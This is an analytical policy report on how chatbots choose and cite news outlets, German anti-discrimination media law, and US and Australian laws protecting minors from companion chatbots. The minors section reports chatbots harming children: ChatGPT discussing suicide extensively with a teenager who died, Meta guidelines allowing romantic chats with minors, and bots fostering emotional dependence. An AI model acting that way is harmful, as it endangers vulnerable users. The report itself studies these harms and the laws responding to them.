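NewsGuard also offers its services to AI companies. The menu on its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* lists products called NewsGuard for AI and FAILSafe for AI, but doesn't show which chatbots, if any, use NewsGuard's scores. A company could use the scores to exclude text from sites with fewer than, say, 60 points from its training data, or to move those sites down a chatbot's search results or remove them. A voter who asked about a party's tax plan would then miss even an accurate article from an excluded site, and the answer would probably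 not mention the exclusion.

The Omnicom order would not prevent this, because it applies to an advertising group, but political pressure might. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google's parent company, alleging that NewsGuard was part of a "censorship cartel". An AI company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has a reason to avoid the ratings, or at least not to publicize that it uses them.

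MRC's complaints about chatbots' sources focused at first on licensing deals. In October 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025) criticised OpenAI for signing far more contracts with left-leaning outlets than with right-leaning ones. Bozell later sent a broader count to Russell Vought, whose office wrote the memo on the federal buying rule. According to NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin*, the count covered 97 agreements between media companies and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and left-leaning outlets had over ten times as many as right-leaning ones. In May 2026 Fox News reported claims by MRC and other critics that chatbots rely on left-wing media and silence opposing views.

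The contracts matter because they can let a company use articles that other publishers withhold, but the number of contracts doesn't show how often a chatbot uses each outlet. Chatbots can cite outlets that have no contract, and one deal may cover several newspapers. NewsBusters calls News Corp the only right-leaning group with such a deal, but News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, which MRC counted as centrist in its study of Apple News. The count also doesn't show whether AI companies turned down conservative publishers or the publishers refused their offers. A direct test would put many questions to a chatbot and record each outlet's share of citations, as independent audits do.

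Bozell's letter to Vought has no legal force. Neither the federal buying rule nor GSA's final contract clause requires chatbots to treat news outlets equally, and Blackburn's draft bill would not either. GSA's June draft came closest because its ban on deliberate slant covered the choice of retrieval sources, but GSA later dropped the ban. An agency could still treat one-sided sourcing as evidence of slant under the buying rule, but it might have to show that the developer intended the slant.

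### Quality control or political exclusion

Defenders of reliability ratings see them as ordinary editing. They argue that most readers can't tell whether a site invents quotations, and that an app that gave every outlet equal space would reward those that spend least on checking. If one political side has more careless outlets, in their view, its outlets will appear less often even if nobody penalises their opinions. NewsGuard adds that its criteria are public and that no government should decide what news people consume.

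Critics say a small group of people with similar backgrounds decides which outlets count as respectable. Bozell points out that Lauren Kern, the editor-in-chief of Apple News, used to work at The New York Times Magazine. He describes a "false mirror" in which older outlets seem to speak for the whole country and conservative ones for a small part of it. Blackburn stresses that more than 150 million Americans have an iPhone with the app preinstalled. A newspaper that loses both its place in the main apps and its advertising suffers the same damage whether the people responsible disliked its politics or its corrections policy.

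The two sides could probably agree that equally accurate outlets should get the same treatment whatever their politics. A researcher could collect articles from both sides about the same events, remove the outlets' names and ask reviewers from both parties to look for errors. If Apple featured accurate articles from conservative outlets less often than equally accurate ones from liberal outlets, or NewsGuard gave the conservative outlets lower scores, the critics would have a strong case. MRC's counts don't measure accuracy, and NewsGuard's examples compare scores that NewsGuard itself assigned.

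The Omnicom order's wording treats a judgment about accuracy as a viewpoint, which would cause trouble if a government applied it to chatbots. When a voter asks about the two tax plans, the chatbot has to choose an article that gets the figures right over one that gets them wrong. The truth-seeking requirement in the federal buying rule depends on chatbots making that choice.

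## Which news outlets chatbots cite, and Germany's rule against discrimination

Unlike the Media Research Center's counts, other researchers' citation counts show which outlets chatbots use. A few outlets get a large share of the citations, which can happen without anyone considering politics, even though it looks like favouritism. German law forbids some online services from discriminating against journalism, and the country's regulators first applied it to AI search in July 2026.

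### How a chatbot comes to cite an outlet

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about two parties' tax plans, which twelve newspapers have covered. The chatbot sends a query to a search index, a stored collection of web pages that the AI company builds or pays another company to use. A program called a crawler fills the index by visiting websites. Two of the newspapers tell AI companies not to crawl their sites. Three others have paywalls, so the crawler may get only a headline and an opening paragraph. The search service ranks the remaining seven articles, typically by how well they match the query, how recent they are and how well known the site is. The chatbot reads the top five and cites the three it uses in its answer.

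Nobody considered politics at any step. But if the five newspapers that dropped out all support Party B, the answer will probably rely on newspapers that support Party A. The voter's wording also affects the answer, because a search for "death tax" brings up different articles from a search for "inheritance tax".

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that ordinary search engines favour a small number of popular outlets, whoever the user is. Google also tends to show more left-leaning sources, while unreliable sites are fairly rare in its results. A chatbot that relies on the same kind of search may inherit these patterns.

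Contracts change what a chatbot can access. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, publishers have mostly responded to AI companies by signing licensing deals, suing them, or occasionally doing both.

Some publishers do not want their content in AI summaries. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator required Google to let publishers withhold their content from the AI summaries in its search engine, according to Cousins (2026) in *Artificial intelligence*. A publisher that opts out will disappear from the summaries, and anyone who only counts citations might wrongly conclude that Google excluded it.

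### Which outlets get the citations

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* is among the largest counts. For *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), researchers took data from the web-analytics company Ahrefs on 4,584 news sites. The data showed how often ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) cited each site. To compare citations with visits, the researchers used a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

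HHI = Σ s_i²

Here s_i is outlet i's share of the citations. If four outlets each had a quarter of the citations, the score would be 0.25. If one had 70% and the other three 10% each, it would be 0.52.

Citations were more concentrated than visits in 67% to 86% of countries, depending on the AI system, so chatbots generally draw on a narrower range of outlets than readers do. Visits are an imperfect comparison, though, since people also go to newspapers' websites for football results and crosswords. The researchers acknowledge that Ahrefs' data collection may have its own biases, and they also counted citations in a second dataset.

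The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, put news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand. That brand was typically four times as prominent as the next one.

According to IPPR's *Revealed*, ChatGPT used the Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, in 58% of its answers, more than any other news brand. Among right-leaning outlets, it used the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in 0%. Together, these four appeared in at most about 8% of answers.

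The results for the BBC suggest that something other than political bias explains this pattern, though a conservative could reasonably call it lopsided. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC at all, although it is Britain's most widely used news source. AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity in 36%, according to Particle.news' *IPPR Finds AI News Tools Skew UK Sources Toward The Guardian*. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, and a company with a political grudge against the BBC would be unlikely to feature it in one product and leave it out of the other.

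IPPR attributes the differences to licensing deals, publishers' blocks and unclear rules on access, according to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*. The Guardian has deals with AI firms and no paywall, while the BBC blocks those firms. These factors explain much of the pattern, but the Sun hardly appeared even though News Corp's contract with OpenAI covers it. Perplexity also cited the BBC despite the block, perhaps because it found copies on other sites or used an index filled by another company's crawler. To isolate political preference, a researcher could start with GB News, which is free to read, and check how often ChatGPT cites equally relevant articles from free left-leaning sites instead.

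### Accuracy, attribution and political balance

Accuracy, attribution and the political balance of sources need separate tests, because a chatbot can do well on any two and badly on the third. Suppose a chatbot says Party B's tax plan has a shortfall of 30 billion. If the real estimate is 13 billion, the answer is inaccurate. If the figure is right but the link leads to a newspaper that never printed it, the attribution is wrong. If both are right but the chatbot always relies on newspapers that support Party A, its sources are politically unbalanced.

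The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test chatbots' accuracy and attribution. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31%. The EBU (2025) announced that October that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

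The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall, but Gemini raised that figure considerably. Its rate was 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three chatbots. If all four supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. A rule based on the overall figure would therefore understate the problem for Gemini and overstate it for the others.

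The broadcasters were also grading products that compete with them for audiences, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. But the grades they gave improved over time, which one would not expect from graders determined to find fault. According to ASIS, a security-industry association, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about its news in February 2025, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU wants to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

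A March 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center covered only attribution. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly (Fortune, 2025). Perplexity was wrong on 37% of queries and Grok 3 on 94%. These tools are well out of date, but the method is still useful because each question has one checkable answer.

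More recent results on accuracy are much better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions on that day's reporting by each of six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The best chatbots got over 90% right. Accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A voter who asks why Party B wants to abolish a tax that it only plans to cut might therefore be less likely to get a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than the open questions people usually ask, because the right answer is among the options.

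The same study found that the chatbots' choice of sources reflected legal considerations and the design of their search systems. This supports IPPR's explanation that access matters, although it doesn't rule out a political preference in the ranking or the model.

Forum AI's May 2026 study put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It found that 90% of election answers failed, a figure that combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Bloomberg Government reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without one, presumably because of slant or sourcing. A regulator would need separate figures for slant and sourcing, since a company would fix a slanted answer by retraining the model or changing its instructions, and a poor choice of sources by changing the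 search.

### Sections 93 and 94 of Germany's media treaty

Germany's 16 states regulate the media, largely through a joint agreement called the Interstate Media Treaty. Sections 93 and 94 apply to "media intermediaries", which are online services that, among other things, gather, select and present journalism from third parties without combining it into a single product of their own. Search engines, social networks and news aggregators normally qualify. The treaty exempts services with fewer than a million users a month in Germany, those that specialise in goods or services for sale, and those that are purely private.

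Section 93 requires an intermediary to disclose the main criteria by which it gathers, selects and presents content, how much weight each criterion has, and how its algorithms work. Users must be able to find this information easily and at any time.

Section 94 forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic outlets whose visibility they strongly influence. According to the official text in Gesetze Bayern's *MStV*, discrimination can take two forms:

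- The service systematically departs from its published criteria to help or harm a particular outlet, without an objectively justified reason.
- The service follows its criteria, but the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder outlets, directly or indirectly.

A chatbot company would commit the first kind of discrimination if it claimed to rank articles by relevance and date but kept moving one newspaper's articles down because the newspaper had criticised the company. It might commit the second if it consistently cited only publishers with a licensing contract and offered contracts only to the largest. In a legal opinion for the German media regulators, law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch give the example of a service that methodically over- or under-represents content because of its politics (Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*).

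The word "indirectly" suggests that an outlet does not always have to prove a political motive, whereas the US federal buying rule bans only intentional slant. But "systematically" means that one missing citation does not break the rule. The regulator may act on its own if the violation is obvious. Otherwise, only the affected outlet can bring a complaint.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Oster and Busch argue that the text of an AI answer is normally the company's own content, since the model condenses and mixes its sources into something new. The company is then liable for that text under general law, but mostly doesn't have the duties of an intermediary. Oster and Busch think this is backwards. If a chatbot spreads an invented story before an election, the company may face no penalty, because false information is not generally illegal and the transparency rules that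 might have exposed the error don't apply.

Links are different because they lead to other people's work. Oster and Busch distinguish between links offered as further reading, which they think is more usual, and links that support a specific statement. They would apply section 94 to the first kind but treat the second kind as part of the company's own text, like footnotes in an essay. Oddly, this means a chatbot that lists five newspapers under its answer would have to treat them fairly, while one that cites a source for each sentence might not.

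Section 93 also fits language models poorly. A company can describe how its search service ranks pages, but the model makes the final choice of sources, and no one has written down criteria or weights for that step. Even a company that describes its search honestly may be unable to explain why the model used one article and not another.

### What German regulators have done

One of the first complaints under section 94 concerned Google News Showcase, a product in which publishers present selected stories. The regulators' joint commission, known as ZAK, did not rule on discrimination because it thought the product probably belonged to another legal category, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) reports that an alliance of media and digital organisations complained about AI Overviews under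 EU law in September 2025. In January 2026, two state regulators opened proceedings against Google and Perplexity over their AI answers (heise online's *AI Overviews*).

On 28 May 2026, a civil court in Munich strengthened the regulators' position. A publishing house and its subsidiary had sued over AI Overviews, and the court held that the summaries are Google's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google said it would appeal.

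On 14 July, ZAK announced its first decisions on AI search. Its chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said, "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers," according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. ZAK also considers them intermediaries when they select and place links. It found that Google had violated the transparency rule and the ban on discrimination. Perplexity had not published the required information or named a representative in Germany. The decisions took effect immediately, and both companies had a month to appeal.

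The discrimination finding is about where Google puts its AI summaries, not which newspapers they cite. ZAK objects that the summaries sit above the ordinary results and push links to journalism down the page, which could harm left-wing and right-wing newspapers equally.

Google could argue that it treats all publishers alike, that the summaries also contain links, and that section 94 does not mention a company's preference for its own content. The third point has some support, because an options paper from the states' broadcasting commission, *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (Rundfunkkommission, 2025), proposed adding an express ban on such self-preference. ZAK can reply that the second form of discrimination covers criteria that unfairly hinder outlets, and that putting one's own text above everyone else's is such a criterion.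 Moving the links up may not help publishers much anyway, because people rarely click on them once they have an answer.

Germany's approach also depends on EU law. Heise online's *State Media Treaty before ECJ* reports that a Berlin court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Germany may apply its transparency rules to companies based in other member states. Google and Meta run their European businesses from Ireland. Under section 94, discrimination is judged by the criteria that section 93 requires companies to publish, so a ruling against section 93 could leave little basis for applying the ban on discrimination.

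### Planned reform

The broadcasting commission's paper also suggested that the states could treat AI services partly as intermediaries and create a new legal category for those that amount to publishers. Its other ideas included compulsory source links, a plausibility check of answers against reliable sources, and a ban on making articles harder to find because they are behind a paywall. Oster and Busch likewise recommend a separate category for AI search, with a ban on discriminating against journalism and a duty to make especially trustworthy outlets easy to find.

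The draft that the heads of the state governments approved on 25 June 2026 contains almost none of this. According to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), the draft mainly adapts German law to EU rules. Its only change to section 94 adds a reference to the European Media Freedom Act's protections for media outlets on very large online platforms. The states intend to sign the draft by January 2027 and bring it into force in August 2027. Until they agree on something broader, regulators will have to apply a rule written for search engines and social networks.

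### Four definitions of equal treatment

People who call for equal treatment of outlets can mean different things. Suppose a regulator asks a chatbot many questions about the two tax plans and collects 100 citations. Four newspapers, all free to read, have covered the plans, and reviewers from both parties have checked their articles for serious errors.

| Newspaper | Leaning | Articles on the plans | Articles with a serious error | Citations |
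|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Left | 400 | 2% | 64 |
| Echo | Left | 100 | 15% | 5 |
| Herald | Right | 100 | 2% | 16 |
| Ledger | Right | 300 | 15% | 15 |

**Equal share per outlet.** Each newspaper should get 25 citations, so the chatbot fails. This definition is easy to check, but owners could gain citations by splitting one newspaper into two, and a newspaper with one article on tax would be due as many citations as one with hundreds.

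**Share in proportion to output.** The newspapers published 900 articles between them, so the Courier should get about 44 citations, the Echo and the Herald 11 each, and the Ledger 33. The chatbot fails again, mainly because it gives the Ledger fewer than half of those 33 citations. But under this definition, a newspaper could become entitled to more citations by publishing more articles of any quality.

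**Balance between left and right.** The chatbot fails under this definition because left-leaning newspapers get 69 citations and right-leaning ones 31. The Media Research Center's counts of Apple News are closest to this definition. A voter benefits from seeing how both sides report a tax plan, but someone has to classify every outlet, and outlets that belong to neither side have no obvious place.

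**Equal treatment of equally reliable outlets.** The chatbot passes this test because it cites equally reliable outlets at the same rate. The Courier and the Herald make serious errors equally rarely, and each gets 16 citations for every 100 articles. The Echo and the Ledger are equally error-prone, and each gets 5.

These definitions conflict, so a company cannot satisfy all of them at once. To reach an even split between left and right, the chatbot would have to move 19 citations to the right-leaning newspapers. If it moved them all from the Courier to the Herald, an article in the Herald would be about three times as likely to be cited as an equally accurate one in the Courier.

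The last definition also depends entirely on the error column. If the reviewers had counted disputed economic forecasts as errors and a second panel did not, the Ledger's error rate might fall to 2%. The Ledger would then be as reliable as the Herald but get less than a third as many citations per article, so the chatbot would fail. Disputes over who rates reliability, such as the one about NewsGuard, would therefore return under any rule of this kind.

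Germany's rule comes closest to the last definition, because it requires companies to treat similar outlets alike unless there is an objective reason for a difference. It does not require equal shares, political balance or a reliability test, and the company chooses its own criteria. If the company had published accuracy as a criterion, the Ledger's low citation rate would probably be lawful. If it had published only relevance and date, the Ledger could ask why its articles were cited so much less than the Herald's when they were equally relevant and recent. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish criteria so vague that nobody can prove they broke them, and regulators would have to insist on more detail under section 93.

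### What a regulator would need to know

The citations in the example are not enough to decide a complaint. Suppose the Herald received only 10 of the 80 citations that went to the two reliable newspapers, when its share of their articles would predict 16. Even if the chatbot treated both newspapers alike, chance would produce a result that low about one time in 18. With ten times as many citations in the same proportions, chance would very rarely produce such a result. As in tests of political slant, the regulator would also have to vary the questions.

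To find the cause of a difference, it would need records that only the company and the publishers have:

- the pages that the search returned for each question, including those the chatbot did not cite
- the sites that blocked the crawler or let it see only part of an article, with dates
- any contract or internal rule that gives licensed publishers priority
- the actual ranking settings, to compare with the published criteria

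With these records, the regulator could see at which stage the Herald lost citations. If its articles rarely appeared in the search results, the ranking or the index was responsible. If they appeared as often as the Courier's but the model seldom cited them, the regulator would have to examine the model. If the Herald had blocked the crawler in March, the regulator should compare the two papers' citations only up to that date.

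German regulators can already demand documents from intermediaries, but some want more power. Medienanstalt NRW, the regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia, asked in its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024) for explicit authority to investigate on its own initiative and for a duty on intermediaries to help establish the facts. A newspaper that suspects discrimination is in an even weaker position, because it can see its own traffic falling but not whether its rivals' traffic has fallen too.

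EU law may provide some of the missing data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has used new rules on researchers' access to data to ask how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. The answer would help show how much publishers as a whole lose from the summaries. To judge whether Google shares the remaining visits fairly among them, a regulator would need figures for each outlet.

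## Laws and bills to protect minors from chatbots

US legislators have moved faster to protect children from chatbots than to regulate chatbots' political slant or treatment of news sources, and the parties have disagreed much less about it. California passed chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026, and Republicans and Democrats in the US Senate have jointly sponsored three bills. Companies often don't know how old their users are, and a teenager may come to treat a chatbot built for homework as a close friend, which complicates all of these laws and bills.

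### The deaths and the Meta guidelines

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died in April 2025. According to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. That count presumably includes messages urging him to get help, and OpenAI has told a court that ChatGPT sent more than 100 of these. Even so, OpenAI had ample warning that something was wrong, because its product had discussed suicide so often with one boy.

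In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children (Rowe 2025, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*). Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The guidelines changed the argument because they showed that a company had approved such conversations in writing, whereas companies could previously describe harmful conversations as failures of their safeguards.

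### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of its maker's intent. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

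Some duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not human. The company may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. The company must also publish details of the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

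When the company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. These requirements don't cover romance, so a chatbot could tell a 13-year-old that it loved her without breaking the law. Meta's guidelines allowed something close to this.

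The duties to minors depend on what a company "knows", a term the law does not define. Cousins calls this an obvious problem. A company can owe a child less if it never asks about age or looks for signs of it than if it finds out.

From 1 July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and which protocols they follow. The office will publish the data. The figures will not show which chatbots are safest, because a high number of referrals could mean either that a chatbot attracts distressed users or that it is good at detecting distress. Legislators had originally planned outside audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, they replaced these with self-reporting and added the exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and some supporters stopped backing the bill as a result.

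Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is higher. Suppose a company never sends break reminders, and a boy it knows to be 14 chats for seven hours without a pause on 30 days. He should have received 60 reminders, so his claim could reach $60,000. As Cousins notes, he would not have to prove a financial loss, but he would have to show that the missing reminders injured him in some way.

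SB 243 does not seem to have led to a reported court case yet. The best-known government action of 2026 was Kentucky's lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI under state law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Bereaved families have mostly relied on ordinary liability law, and SB 243 leaves those claims intact. An extra claim worth $1,000 per violation would add little to a parent's suit over a child's death.

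### Adam's Law

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill in 2025, *AB 1064*, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behavior such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual talk. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce such content, so the safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that outcome.

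On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The same day, he approved a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

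The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets a company benefit from not knowing a user's age. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). For the first option, the law relies mainly on an age bracket that the user's phone or app store passes on. The bracket reveals much less than a passport scan, but it is only as reliable as the age recorded on the phone or in the app store. The second option avoids age checks but treats adults as children until the company knows otherwise.

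GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) carries the full text. From 1 July 2027, minors get default settings that only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with looser conditions from the age of 16
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots

If the child's account has no parent's account linked to it, nobody can change these settings.

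The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. These rules cover romantic talk, which SB 243 does not cover, but they are harder to test than a time limit. A reply such as "I'm always here if you want to talk" might comfort a lonely child or encourage reliance on the chatbot, depending on the rest of the conversation.

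If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text allows a company to choose the crisis line instead. This protects a teenager whose parents are the cause of her distress, but a parent who has linked the accounts may still not be told of the threat. The company is required to notify a parent, if practicable, only after a child has died or seriously harmed herself and the company knows that this was based on her conversations with the chatbot.

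Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left the time limits off for 100,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Private lawsuits are harder to bring than under SB 243. A child must have suffered actual harm, emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and there is no minimum award. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, included a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk and allowed punitive damages, but the final law does neither. Enforcement will therefore depend on how many cases prosecutors bring.

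Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditors can open a test account for a 14-year-old and check whether the chatbot stops after an hour. Their job will be easier than that of auditors under Senator Blackburn's plan, who would have to decide what viewpoint discrimination means. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably include many specialist companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032. Industry groups objected to the bill's cost and its overlap with other laws, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

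Adam's Law may also leave a gap in protection. It deletes SB 243's duties to users a company knows are minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect, but most of the replacements start six months later. In the meantime, neither law seems to require companies to remind children to take breaks.

### The GUARD Act

The three Senate bills differ mainly in who decides whether a teenager may use a chatbot. Under the GUARD Act, Congress would decide, by banning AI companions for everyone under 18 even if a parent consented. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, at a press conference attended by parents whose children had died or harmed themselves (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025)).

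The May 2026 version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would require age verification only for AI companions and set penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. The original bill required every chatbot user to prove their age and set penalties of up to $100,000, but the Senate Judiciary Committee changed both provisions. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved they were adults, for example with an identity document, a credit card or age data from an app store that had checked an identity document. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual conduct or induces them to commit suicide.

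The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the bill would force many companies to collect sensitive identity data and would cut teenagers off from tools they use daily. The EFF's warning about customer-service bots and search assistants applies more to the bill's original text than to the committee's version. The privacy objection still applies to companion chatbots and may be strongest there, because someone who tells a chatbot about his depression has good reason not to want his driving licence attached to the account. The committee's version limits what data companies may collect, how long they may keep it and whom they may share it with, which reduces the damage from a leak but cannot rule one out. Supporters can fairly reply that a ban would protect very few children if they could evade it by typing a false birth date. No age check is fully accurate, and courts have not settled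 how far the First Amendment allows such requirements for chatbots.

Another objection is that teenagers would lose a source of help. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches and that the bill leaves parents no say. The tutoring example is weak, since a program that only explains algebra would hardly count as a companion under the committee's definition. Emotional support is a better example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes the hope that companions might ease loneliness, and a gay teenager in a hostile family may have only a chatbot to talk to at midnight. The sponsors' best answer is that Adam Raine also confided in a chatbot, and that a product can deepen a child's isolation by keeping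 the child from talking to people. Chatbots could plausibly have either effect, but a flat ban treats every child as if they only worsen isolation.

### The CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act

As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would require a family account for a child under 13. For a user aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and obtain consent, and the parent could also choose to create a family account. The account would let parents limit the child's time, switch off notifications and read a full record of the child's conversations. The bill's sponsors are the Republican Ted Cruz, the Democrat Brian Schatz, and John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who later wrote the SAFE KIDS Act.

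The bill does not require age checks. A company has duties when it knows a user's age or when the circumstances would have made it clear to a reasonable person. This standard is stricter than SB 243's, which requires that the company "knows", and companies would collect less data than under the GUARD Act, but they could still fail to identify many children. The bill also covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, so it might not cover a chatbot inside Instagram, even though the scandal over Meta's guidelines helped bring chatbots to Congress's attention.

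Parents' full access to conversations is the hardest part of the bill to defend. It could help a parent spot a crisis early, but a 16-year-old who knows her father can read everything will probably not ask the chatbot what to do about his drinking. The bill as introduced makes no exception for a child who fears a parent.

The SAFE KIDS Act would largely preserve children's access to chatbots and make companies responsible for the design. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* (Office of Senator John Curtis, 2026) gives children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support as one reason for the bill. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a company to treat every user as a child unless it had established that the user was an adult. The company would use age-estimation technology and could also accept an age signal from an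 operating system or app store. If two signals conflicted, the younger age would count.

The *SAFE KIDS ACT* (Office of Senator John Curtis, 2026) would require a chatbot company to assess risks to children before launch, before each major update and once a year. The company would have to remind children at least every 30 minutes that they are talking to AI. It could not knowingly or recklessly offer them a chatbot whose output is designed to isolate them from family and friends or become their main source of emotional support. The words "knowingly or recklessly" matter because a chatbot might encourage dependence without anyone planning it. The required risk assessments would make it hard for a company to skip testing and then claim ignorance. The bill would also add yearly independent audits and oversight by the FTC.

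**Where the bills stand.** According to ITIF, the GUARD Act was awaiting a vote of the full Senate in late June 2026. The CHATBOT Act also cleared its committee, unanimously, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The version it approved also required reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. Curtis and Schiff introduced their bill on 23 June. None of the three appears to have become law by the November election, and like Blackburn's draft, they will have to start again in the next Congress if the current one does not pass them. Each has sponsors from both parties, so their prospects do not depend much on which party is in charge, but the new Democratic majority will have to choose between three quite different mechanisms. The GUARD Act would leave state laws in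 force if they protect users at least as well, so it would not necessarily replace Adam's Law.

### Australia's codes

Australia already requires age checks for some chatbots. Under its Online Safety Act, industry groups draft codes, which become binding when the online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. The codes that cover companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. Companies must keep minors away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must check users' ages where their chatbots pose a high risk of producing such material. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million (roughly US$32 million).

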